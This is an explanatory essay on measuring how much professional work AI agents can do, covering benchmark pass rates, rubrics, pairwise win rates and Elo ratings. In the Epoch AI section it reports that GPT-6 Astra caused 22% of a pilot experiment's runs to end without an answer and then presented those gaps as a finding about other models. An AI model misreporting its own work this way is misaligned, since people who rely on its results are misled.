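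Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score on GDPx at launch, with 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. But GPT-6.2 Astra passes 47.5% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam v1.1. The two benchmarks use different tasks and grade them differently, and neither pass rate is the "true" share of work that the model can do. Low scores on GDPx are also partly intended. Kan and colleagues consider its difficulty an advantage, because a benchmark on which every model scores near the top can't separate future models.

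Refusals also lower overall GDPx scores, because safety filters sometimes stop models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second leaderboard that leaves out these three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. They consider both versions defensible. The second is arguably the better guide to how intelligent a model is. But an estimate of how much work a customer can hand over must count a refusal as a failure, because the customer still has to do the task.

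### From a pass rate to a share of work

To estimate how much work agents can do, we need to know how much time people spend on each type of task as well as how often agents succeed at it. If type *i* takes up a share *wᵢ* of all working hours, and agents succeed at it at a rate *sᵢ*, then

share of work = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *wₙsₙ*

The shares *w* add up to 100%. Suppose an office does three types of work.

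| Type of work | Success rate | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|
| Routine reports | 60% | 70% |
| Detailed analyses | 20% | 25% |
| Strategic plans | 0% | 5% |

Suppose an office spends 70% of its hours on reports, 25% on a second kind of task, and 5% on plans, and an agent succeeds on 60%, 20%, and 0% of them, respectively. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, the agent's pass rate would be 27%, the average of the three rates. Weighted by hours, the agent could do 0.70 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% + 0.05 × 0%, or 47%, of the office's work. In an office that spends 5% of its hours on reports and 70% on plans, the same agent could do only 8% of the work.

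The tiers of Agents' Last Exam show how much the weights could matter for a real model, although they aren't types of work. GPT-6 Astra passes 52.2% of the tasks in the easiest tier, 30.9% in the middle tier and 10.5% in the hardest. If 70% of working hours went to tasks like those in the easiest tier, 25% to the middle and 5% to the hardest, the model could do 45% of the work. If 5% went to the easiest and 70% to the hardest, it could do 18%.

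The benchmark weights fields by their number of tasks, not by working hours. Version 1.1 has 14 tasks in the physical sciences and two in law, so the physical sciences count seven times as much in the overall result. Business and finance has 19 tasks, as many as health and medicine. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, Sun and colleagues found average scores of roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics but below 25% in education. The overall score would therefore fall if the benchmark had more education tasks and rise if it had more in computational mathematics.

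The formula can also be misleading within each type of work if it counts tasks instead of hours. If an agent passes nine one-hour tasks and fails one that takes 24 hours, it succeeds at 90% of the tasks but covers only nine of the 33 hours, or 27%. Since agents tend to fail more often on longer tasks, as their time horizons show, the share of tasks passed will usually overstate the share of hours covered.

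Some professional work is also missing from every benchmark. Suppose that testable tasks make up 60% of an office's hours, and agents succeed at 47% of that part, weighted by hours. Agents can then do between 28% and 68% of all the work, depending on how much of the untested 40% they can do. Measuring the testable tasks better would not narrow this range, because its width depends on the untested work. Even the 28% does not account for the time people spend explaining tasks to agents and checking the results.

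### Tasks that people actually hand over

A company can avoid some of these problems by counting the tasks its own staff give to agents. OpenAI did this for its researchers in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026. It estimated that in October, agents completed, without help, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

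This figure is closer to real use than a benchmark result. Nobody had to rewrite the tasks so that a program could grade them, and each kind of task counts in proportion to how often researchers delegate it. But the 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. They presumably keep many tasks that they expect an agent to fail, and many that are quicker to do than to explain. The success rate on all two-to-four-hour research tasks could therefore be much lower.

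The researchers also change which tasks they delegate as agents improve, which makes the trend hard to interpret. Suppose a team has 100 tasks a month. In spring, it delegates the 30 easiest, and agents complete 15 of them, or 50%. By autumn, it delegates 80, and agents complete 32, or 40%. The success rate has fallen even though agents complete more than twice as many of the team's tasks. The rise from 23% to 46% between March and October understates the improvement if OpenAI's researchers similarly began delegating harder tasks, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

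A pass rate also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI reported success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the combined rate would be 68%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 36%.

OpenAI's researchers are also unusual users. They know the models well, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which few other employers would pay. Even for this group, OpenAI could measure the share of work that agents can do only by testing agents on a random sample of all the researchers' tasks, including those that no researcher would normally delegate.

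## When is a piece of work good enough to use?

Every success rate, including the 46% that OpenAI reported for its researchers' delegated tasks, depends on where someone draws the line between finished and unfinished work. For the person who has to use the work, that line is sufficiency, which means the work meets the standard for its use, so they can accept it without repairing it.

The same piece of work can be good enough for one use and not for another. The memo on the bakery loan, which doesn't mention that the landlord can end the lease early, is good enough for a loan officer who wants some background before meeting the owner. It may also do as a draft for the bank's credit committee if a lawyer will read the lease before the bank lends anything. But if the committee will decide on the memo alone, the omission could cost the bank much of the loan.

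The cost of an error also determines how much checking the work needs. Suppose a memo has a 2% chance of containing a serious mistake, and an hour's check would catch it. If the mistake would cost $500, the expected loss is $10, and the check isn't worth an analyst's time. At $500,000, the expected loss is $10,000, and the check is clearly worth doing.

A rubric can reflect these differences only if the people writing it know who will use the work and for what. Examiners in medical education have formal methods for setting a pass mark, but benchmark publishers more often adopt the standard of someone who uses the work, such as an employer or a client.

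### Epoch AI's test of its own work

For the Epoch Automation Reports of October 2026, Hong and colleagues graded six models with rubrics that list what Epoch AI would expect of an employee. The models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch AI's regular work. According to Mantell and Stewart, these covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

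Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, at 65%. Hong and colleagues consider that score a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every deliverable if an employee had submitted it. Someone would still have to find and fix each mistake before the work could be used.

One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why partial credit can mislead. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, even though its own limit had caused them. Good code and clear writing in the rest of the report could earn partial credit, but they would not make that finding safe to use.

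Fable 5.1 failed at graphic design even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's style. Its graph was too crowded to communicate well, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart for the same task. An editor can see at a glance that a chart is cluttered, but anyone who doesn't check why the answers are missing could easily overlook the flaw in the pilot experiment.

Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates this step. That reliability is enough for charts, presumably because a bad one is easy to spot and quick to replace, but it might not be enough for a pilot experiment.

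Removing the task also lowered the average score. If the leading models scored close to 100% on it, adding it to the other 11 tasks would raise their average from 65% to about 68%. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the average could stay flat even as Epoch AI automates more of its work.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an earlier trial in which agents attempted a single researcher's tasks and failed all of them. In November 2026, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of general capability. The models may still have made progress, since a model could improve from 65% to 90% and fall short of the standard both times.

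### Would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index judges work by a client's standard. Mazeika and colleagues collected 550 past projects from 358 freelancers recruited through the platform Upwork, added some from other sources and removed unsuitable ones, leaving 240. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. None requires physical labour or contact with the client. Each project consists of the brief, the input files and the deliverable a professional produced.

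Evaluators rate the agent's deliverable on a three-point scale. It gets a 1 if a reasonable client would not accept it, a 2 if a client would accept it and it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and a 3 if it is also better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3.

This scale combines two standards, whether a client would accept the work and whether it is as good as the freelancer's. A client might happily accept a logo that is slightly worse than the freelancer's, but the scale has no clear score for it. If evaluators give such work a 1, the automation rate understates how much of the agents' work is good enough to use.

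Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that three evaluators judge each deliverable by majority vote, and that evaluators agree 94.4% of the time. Agreement could be this high even if the evaluators judged poorly, because agents fail nearly all the projects. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would also agree 94% of the time. It would be more useful to know how often evaluators agree on the deliverables that at least one of them accepts.

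At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Many of the failures were obvious. Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6% of failed projects, incomplete work in 35.7%, and technical problems such as corrupt or empty files in 17.6%. A project could have more than one problem.

In June 2026, *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) reported that the top score had barely moved, at 4.17%. A month later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some reports, including Import AI (2026), give 16.1% for Fable 5. This earlier figure covered only 218 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete, according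 to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. At launch, agents could spend at most $30 per project. In July, the limit was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models, and each project could run for up to 24 hours. The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent that criticises each deliverable as a demanding client would, so that the first agent can revise it.

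Even Fable 5's better work often fell short of what a client would accept. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but up close its prongs were crudely rounded. The Center for AI Safety gives two more examples, an animated advertisement and a floor plan with renders, and says that a client would not accept any of the three as finished.

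It can be hard to judge whether a client would accept the work. For the floor plan project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. The 3D model was crude and malformed, but an evaluator would discover this only by opening it.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate for earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of those the judge accepted were not good enough. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, which made it useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often their work was usable.

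In METR's tests, agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer, but in the Remote Labor Index their success rate stays flat or rises slightly as the time a professional needed increases. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. A client therefore can't assume that an agent will manage the short projects and fail the long ones.

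### Passing the tests and getting merged

In software, a project's maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change into the code that everyone uses. Automated tests can show that the change works in the cases they cover. Maintainers also care whether it's readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project, because they will have to work with it for years.

METR compared the two standards in August 2025, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. About 38% of the agent's changes passed the tests, but none was ready to merge. Typical problems were missing tests, missing documentation and poor code quality. METR estimated that fixing each passing change would take another 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

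In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by agents. About half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests were not good enough to merge, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

The agents had only one chance to get each change right, so the results measure how often a maintainer could merge the first version. Human contributors normally receive comments and revise their code, and an agent could do the same. The share an agent could get merged after a round or two of comments will therefore be higher.

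### A correct answer that leaves out a deadline

Finley and colleagues extended their DAYJOB benchmark to tax in October 2026, and one of the new tasks shows how an answer can be correct but insufficient. In it, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024, asks whether completing the sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. US homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly told Anna that both dates would satisfy this rule.

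But it left out that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. If her buyer pulled out and the next sale took until that autumn, she could lose the exclusion. At a tax rate of 15%, this would cost her up to $37,500.

The answer would be enough for a tax adviser who knows the rule and only wants the two dates checked. Anna is asking because she doesn't know the rule, so she needs the deadline even though she didn't ask for it.

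OpenAI's Astra overlooked the deadline in all five attempts, while Claude Opus found it in all five. Running Astra again probably wouldn't have helped. Opus isn't safe to use without review either. In another task, Claude Opus 5.5 told a separating couple, without checking, that they weren't legally married, and based its advice about their retirement accounts on that assumption.

The benchmark has 50 tasks, many containing problems the client hasn't noticed. In one, the owner of a company that services silos assumes it operates only in Alabama, but a log shows its crews working in five states. The agent has to find such evidence among a median of 30 files per task, and among 123 in one task.

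Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest pass rate, at 10.8%. Claude Fable 5.1 passes 9.6% of its attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 passes 9.2%. If each model attempted all 50 tasks five times, Sonnet passed three more of its 250 attempts than Fable did.

An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. If Anna's task has 20 or more criteria and only one concerns the deadline, an answer that fails only that one would still pass.

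### What is failed work worth?

Hong and colleagues note that flawed outputs can still be helpful. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a researcher at Scale AI who worked on the Remote Labor Index, told Dunham that an agent might cut a half-hour task to ten minutes, as long as a person reviews the result. So a client might refuse to pay for a deliverable that would have saved the freelancer most of a day.

How much time an agent saves depends on how long people spend reviewing its work and repairing the failures. If *v* is the review time, *p* the pass rate and *R* the time it takes to repair a failed deliverable, then

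expected human time = *v* + (1 − *p*) × *R*

Suppose a lawyer takes eight hours to write a memo. An agent writes her memos instead, she spends an hour reviewing each one, and 27% pass, about the same as the best result on Vals AI's version of the legal test. If a failed memo takes three hours to repair, she spends an average of 1 + 0.73 × 3 = 3.2 hours per memo and saves about 60% of her time. If she has to rewrite every failed memo from scratch, she spends an average of 1 + 0.73 × 8 = 6.8 hours and saves only about 15%.

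The table shows how the saving changes with the pass rate.

| Pass rate | Time saved with three-hour repairs | Time saved with eight-hour redos |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | −3% |
| 27% | 60% | 15% |
| 50% | 69% | 38% |
| 90% | 84% | 78% |

At low pass rates, repair time matters more than the pass rate. At a 27% pass rate, cutting repair time from eight hours to three saves an additional 46% of the lawyer's time. If repairs take three hours, raising the pass rate from 27% to 50% saves only another 9%.

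If failed work is worthless, the agent saves time only when its pass rate is higher than the review time divided by the length of the job. With one hour of review for an eight-hour job, the pass rate has to be above 12.5%. With three hours of review, it has to be above 37.5%, so the agent with a 27% pass rate would waste the lawyer's time.

Few publishers measure repair time. METR estimated that repair takes about a third as long as the full job, which would be two hours and 40 minutes for an eight-hour task, close to the three hours in the example. But that estimate applies only to code that had already passed its tests. Other failed work could take much longer to repair. For instance, somebody would have to rerun Astra's pilot experiment with a higher limit and rewrite the conclusions.

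The review can also miss errors. Let *u* be the share of faulty deliverables whose faults the reviewer overlooks, and *C* the cost of such a fault, in hours of work. Then

expected human time = *v* + (1 − *p*) × [(1 − *u*) × *R* + *u* × *C*]

Suppose the lawyer overlooks the problem in one in ten faulty memos, and each overlooked problem later takes up 40 hours of the firm's time. If repairs take three hours, the average time per memo rises from 3.2 to 5.9 hours, and the saving falls from 60% to 26%. If each overlooked problem takes up 69 hours, the saving disappears.

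A fair comparison also has to count mistakes in the lawyer's own memos. If 3% of those memos contained a problem that nobody noticed, and each one wasted as many hours as a problem in the agent's memos, the agent would still save time as long as each problem wasted less than about 117 hours.

Omissions are especially easy to overlook. A reviewer can check every statement in the advice to Anna, find them all true, and still not notice the missing deadline. She has to know the rule or work out the answer herself to notice it. A thorough review can therefore take nearly as long as the original job, particularly when the important evidence is in one of 123 files.

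The calculation also leaves out what the agent costs. In the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, while the median project price was $200. If the agent used its full budget every time, each accepted project would cost about $950, compared with an average human price of $633. The figure for Opus 4.8, which had a lower limit, would be about $600. Actual spending was lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the limits so that most projects would finish without reaching them. Clients could reduce the cost by having someone repair the failed work or by giving agents only the kinds of projects they do well.

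### What would people score?

A 10.8% pass rate for tax work is low, but without a human score on the same rubric, readers can't tell how much of the failure is due to the agent and how much to a standard that few people would meet. Human tax professionals might not score 100% either, because they get tired, overlook files and disagree about what belongs in a memo.

METR's comparison on SWE-bench Verified includes a human baseline. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. If they approved 34% of an agent's changes, the agent's approval rate would be half that of the human work, even though the 34% alone would suggest that two thirds of the agent's work was unusable.

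The headline results of the main rubric benchmarks rarely compare AI models with human professionals. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis rank only AI models on the legal test, and Finley and colleagues announced their tax results as a ranking of models. Tax experts checked every tax task for correctness, completeness and solvability. Their checks are evidence that a good answer exists, but they don't show how often a typical tax professional would produce one on the first attempt.

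The Remote Labor Index uses a freelancer's deliverable as the reference for each project, but it has no human pass rate. The reference meets the standard by definition. A second freelancer given the same brief might not match it, especially in design, where clients' tastes differ. If evaluators accepted 60% of the second freelancers' work, Fable 5's 15.8% pass rate would be about a quarter of the human rate.

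Epoch AI's rubrics describe the work it expects from employees, whose first drafts may not meet that standard. Hong and colleagues say that the models' work would have needed revision, but editors revise most people's drafts too. To compare agents with employees, Epoch AI would have to grade first drafts from both, or grade both after they had revised their work in response to comments.

Argon's 27.1% on the legal test doesn't show whether AI is better or worse than lawyers at this work, because the published results include no human baseline. If experienced associates met every criterion on 30% of the same tasks, Argon would be nearly as good as they are by this measure, but it would be far behind if they did so on 90%.

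A human baseline would also test the rubric. A law firm could take old memos that clients had used without trouble, remove the authors' names and have the same judges grade them. If only half passed, the rubric would be stricter than the work required, and many of the agent's failed memos might be good enough to use. If nearly all passed, a failure would be a much stronger reason to send a memo back.

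## What does a percentage mean for work that has no top mark?

Two pieces of work can both be good enough to use while one is clearly better. Suppose a furniture company asks for a strategy memo on opening shops abroad and receives two. The board could act on either, but one compares more countries and explains the risks better. A third memo could improve on both. Such work has open-ended quality, which means it can keep improving after it is good enough to use and has no natural maximum.

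A percentage is a share of a total. If an agent processes 80 of 100 invoices correctly, the total is the number of invoices, and anyone can count the 20 that remain. A strategy memo has no natural total, so a score of 80% is a share of whatever the rubric's writer chose to list.

### How the rubric's author sets the total

Suppose the rubric for the furniture memo has 20 criteria and the agent meets 12, so it scores 60%. Another author adds 20 easy criteria, such as giving the memo a title and naming each country it discusses. The agent meets all of these, so it scores 32 out of 40, or 80%, for the same memo. A stronger agent that met 16 of the original criteria and all the easy ones would rise from 80% to 90%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between the two agents shrinks from 20 points to 10.

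Changing the weights can reverse the ranking. The table shows two memos with separate marks for analysis and presentation.

| | Analysis | Presentation | Analysis counts 70% | Analysis counts 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo A | 90% | 40% | 75% | 55% |
| Memo B | 60% | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Directors who will decide on the strategy themselves might reasonably prefer the first set of weights, and a chief executive who has to show the memo to investors might reasonably prefer the second.

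Equal steps in a score also needn't be equal steps in quality. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) tested agents on work without a single correct answer, including turning design files into working web pages. An expert rated the pages from 1 to 5. A page rated 3 or lower fails, a 4 still needs one "engineering sprint" (usually a week or two of a team's work), and a 5 is ready for use. Two pages rated 4 have the same average as one rated 5 and one rated 3, but the first pair needs two sprints of repairs, while the second has one finished page and one failure.

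The number of points on a grading scale can change the score. Gupta and Chandwani had an AI judge grade the same teaching videos and presentations on a three-point and a five-point scale, then converted both sets of grades to a range from 0 to 1. All three agents averaged two to four percentage points higher on the five-point scale, but their ranking didn't change.

Even a full score shows only that the work met the rubric's criteria. An agent that recommends franchising earns nothing extra if the rubric's author never considered that option. A rubric made up of required points may also have no criterion for invented facts. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, experts in Harvey's preference studies named hallucinations as a main reason for preferring one otherwise comprehensive answer over another.

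### GDPval compares deliverables instead

GDPval's graders only have to decide which of two deliverables is better, so the benchmark doesn't need a total. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and supplied the deliverables.

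The published results come from a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The experts who ranked the unlabelled deliverables also saw the request and the source files. A comparison took more than an hour on average.

The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because an expert familiar with the models' habits could have guessed which deliverable came from an AI. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

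In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated better than or as good as the professional's. It was strongest on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. The leader therefore depended on the file format, with Claude best for PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, and GPT-5 best for plain text. The occupations that produce plain text also differ from those that produce slides, so the format may not be the only cause of the difference.

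The models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. GPT-5's win rate also fell when Patwardhan and colleagues made it work out more of the context itself. They shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average by leaving out details such as where to find the data.

Newer models score much higher. *AI Benchmark Update* (June 2026) gives a GDPval result of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and attributes the figure to OpenAI. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard gives both a win rate and a rate that adds ties. Only the win rate shows how often the agent did better than the professional.

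Because expert grading is slow, Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. They scored agreement between two verdicts as 1 if they matched, 0.5 if only one was a tie, and 0 if they were opposite. Average agreement was 66% between the grader and experts, and 71% between experts. Two people who picked winners by coin toss would average 50%.

The automated grader agrees with experts nearly as often as they agree with each other, but that is a low standard. It agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. It also cannot grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as their need for internet access.

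### What a win rate depends on

A win rate depends on the opponent as much as on the agent. Suppose an agent's memos have the same average quality and spread as those of experienced professionals. The agent would win half of its comparisons against a single professional's memo, but only a quarter against the best of three professionals' memos. It would win more than half against memos by trainees.

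The winner of a pairwise comparison can still be unusable. In LH-Bench, an expert compared pairs of web pages built by agents and separately rated their quality. Only 60% of the winning pages scored at least 4, the passing mark, and some of those still needed another sprint of work.

A win rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that a company can hand over half of the work. Somebody has to read all the deliverables to find the good ones. For GDPval's public tasks, a professional needs an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If she keeps the half that beat her own standard and redoes the rest, she spends

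109 + 0.5 × 404 = 311 minutes per task

and saves 23% of her time. For GPT-5, Patwardhan and colleagues used a win rate of 39.0% and estimated that this approach would be 1.12 times as fast as working without AI, a saving of about 11%. With GPT-4o, whose win rate was 12.5%, the work would take about 15% longer than without AI.

These estimates may be too pessimistic, because they count a deliverable as worthless if it loses to the professional's, when it might be only slightly worse.

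### How bad were the losing deliverables?

A win rate counts a loss the same whether the memo had clumsy headings or recommended fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked other experts how serious the failures were in a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost.

The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could use the work but the human's was stronger. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were catastrophic, meaning that using the work would do harm, for instance by insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. In another 23% of the ratings, the new expert disagreed with the first and preferred the model's work, which leaves about 48% for "acceptable but subpar".

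So the second group of experts considered about seven in ten of the losing deliverables usable. If GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, then at most about 18% of its deliverables both lost and were bad or catastrophic, and at most about 2% both lost and were catastrophic. The 39% win rate greatly understates how much of the work would be good enough for a user with a low standard.

These ratings can't show what share of the work was usable, because they cover only the losses. Some of the winning deliverables may also have been bad, since the professional's work could have been worse. A 2% rate of catastrophic failures may matter more than any other result, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of time and money saved leave out the cost of such mistakes.

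### From win rates to ratings

Comparing many models with the same human deliverables becomes less informative over time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe their measure as having no upper limit, but a win rate can't exceed 100%. Two models that nearly always beat the professional would have almost the same score, even if one were much better. The paper's solution is to replace the human's work with that of increasingly strong models. A rating scale does this continuously by comparing the models with each other.

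The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each agent a strength *s*. The chance that agent A beats agent B is

*s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B)

An agent with a strength of 3 would therefore beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. A computer searches for the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Elo ratings put these strengths on a logarithmic scale. If A's rating is *d* points higher than B's, A's expected win rate is

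1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

| Lead in Elo points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

By this formula, raising a win rate from 50% to 60% takes about 70 points, while raising it from 89% to 99% takes about 435. Two gains of ten percentage points can therefore represent very different amounts of progress.

Elo points measure how consistently judges prefer one agent's work, not how much better that work is for the user. If one agent's memos are always very slightly better than another's and every judge notices, the first agent wins every time and the rating gap becomes enormous. The gap can be close to zero even when the memos differ greatly, if judges disagree about which is better.

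The formula also assumes that a single number can describe each agent. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should beat C 76% of the time. That prediction can fail when agents have different strengths. In GDPval, for example, Claude and GPT-5 differed in their strengths on slides and plain text. An agent's rating then depends on how many of the benchmark's tasks require each format.

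### GDPval-AA has no ceiling and no pass mark

Artificial Analysis uses such a scale for GDPval-AA, its own version of the benchmark. Models attempt the 220 public tasks in the firm's harness, with up to 250 turns per task. The firm then picks one of three AI judges to compare each pair of deliverables, which are labeled A and B in random order. The firm first pairs models broadly, then concentrates on pairs with similar ratings, whose results are harder to predict and therefore more informative. A tie counts as half a win for each model.

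The current method also allows for judges who sometimes choose the worse deliverable. A 100-point lead would therefore give an expected win rate of 64% with a perfectly reliable judge, and somewhat closer to 50% with a real one.

In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of at least 25 points, so the order of the top three could easily be chance. A 10-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 51%.

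The number 1866 has no meaning on its own, because only differences between ratings affect expected win rates. Artificial Analysis therefore has to fix one point on the scale, and it has changed that point several times. The first version had a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 led with 1428, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1000, added more judges and raised the turn limit from 100 to 250. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced another change to the scale along with a new version of its overall index. The current scale sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, at 1600.

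In early June, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* put Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769. About two weeks later, after the change, their scores were 1638 and 1531. Opus 4.8's score fell 252 points, though the model had not gotten worse. Its lead over GPT-5.5 went from 121 points to 107, so its expected win rate against it barely moved, from 67% to 65%.

With human performance set at 1000, GPT-5.5's rating of 1531 implies that it would beat the human work about 96% of the time. OpenAI reported 84.9% for the same model. If that figure includes ties, counting them as half-wins would widen the gap. Differences between the harnesses may explain part of the gap, and AI judges may also rate AI work higher than human experts do. Whatever the cause, a rating built mostly from comparisons between models is weak evidence of how those models compare with people.

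A rating scale has no ceiling, since a better model can always score above the current leader. It also has no pass mark. Opus 5.5's lead of 266 points over the reference model means that judges should prefer its work about 82% of the time, but a client might still accept the work of both models or reject both.

Elo ratings can also be converted into percentages. For its overall index, Artificial Analysis converts ratings from AA-Briefcase, its benchmark of office projects, by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A rating of 1500 becomes 50%, and 2500 becomes 100%. If the firm had set the top at 3000, the same 1500 would become 40%. The firm says it may change these limits as models improve.

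### Combining expert rubrics with preferences

Graders can use rubrics to identify what is wrong with a deliverable and comparisons to find out which deliverable people prefer. Gupta and Chandwani use both in LH-Bench, which has 33 web design tasks and 183 chapters of teaching material. For the web pages, three AI judges grade how the agent worked, a fourth compares screenshots of the result with the original design, and a human expert compares finished pages side by side.

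Gupta and Chandwani first had an AI write the rubrics for the agent's working process, then had experienced engineers write new ones. Each of the engineers' criteria describes something a judge can see in the record of the run, such as whether the agent created a file of colours and fonts before it built the page. They measured the judges' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the same 92 runs, kappa rose from 0.46 with the AI's rubrics to 0.60 with the engineers'. The number of rubrics also fell from eight to four, so expert authorship may not explain the whole improvement.

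But AI judges that agree with each other can still disagree with people. On individual runs, the kappa between the AI judges and the human expert was 0.08 for the finished page and 0.06 for the working process, which is close to chance. They agreed more on the overall ranking, which put Codex and Claude Code ahead of Google's Gemini CLI. Averaging over many runs can reveal a difference between agents that the judges can't reliably detect in a single run.

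The human preferences are also limited evidence. A single expert made all 135 comparisons of web pages, so the results partly reflect one person's taste. Those comparisons didn't distinguish between the top two agents, but the AI judges' scores did. Gupta and Chandwani therefore warn against assuming that a small difference in AI judges' scores reflects a difference people would notice.

### Do judges reward polish and length?

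The teaching material provides some evidence that AI judges give too much weight to polish. The table shows how often each agent won when human experts and an AI judge assessed the same 275 pairs of chapters.

| Agent | Human experts | AI judge, five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 81.5% | 69.0% |
| Codex | 34.2% | 33.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 34.2% | 47.8% |

Human experts rated Codex and Gemini CLI equally, but the AI judge scored Gemini CLI almost 15 points higher. Gupta and Chandwani think the judge probably gave too much weight to production polish and too little to accurate content. They didn't test this directly, for example by showing the judge the same content with different production quality.

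Human experts care about polish too. In GDPval, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted it to convert its files to images, inspect them and fix any problems. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. They also told it to check that its work was complete, so better formatting may not account for the whole gain.

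Whether a preference for polish is a bias depends on the work. A consultant who has to present slides to a client the next morning would be right to prefer the tidy set. For an internal calculation that nobody else will see, correct figures matter far more than neat formatting.

A longer answer can score higher even with an unbiased judge, because it has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria and the extra text loses no points unless the rubric penalises padding. This is presumably why Artificial Analysis adjusts its HealthBench scores for length. In a comparison, a judge may also mistake a longer memo for a more thorough one. A publisher could check for this by adding two pages of repetition to a finished memo and having judges compare the two versions. If the padded memo won more than half the time, the win rate would partly measure length.

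## Should legal work be scored all or nothing, or by degrees?

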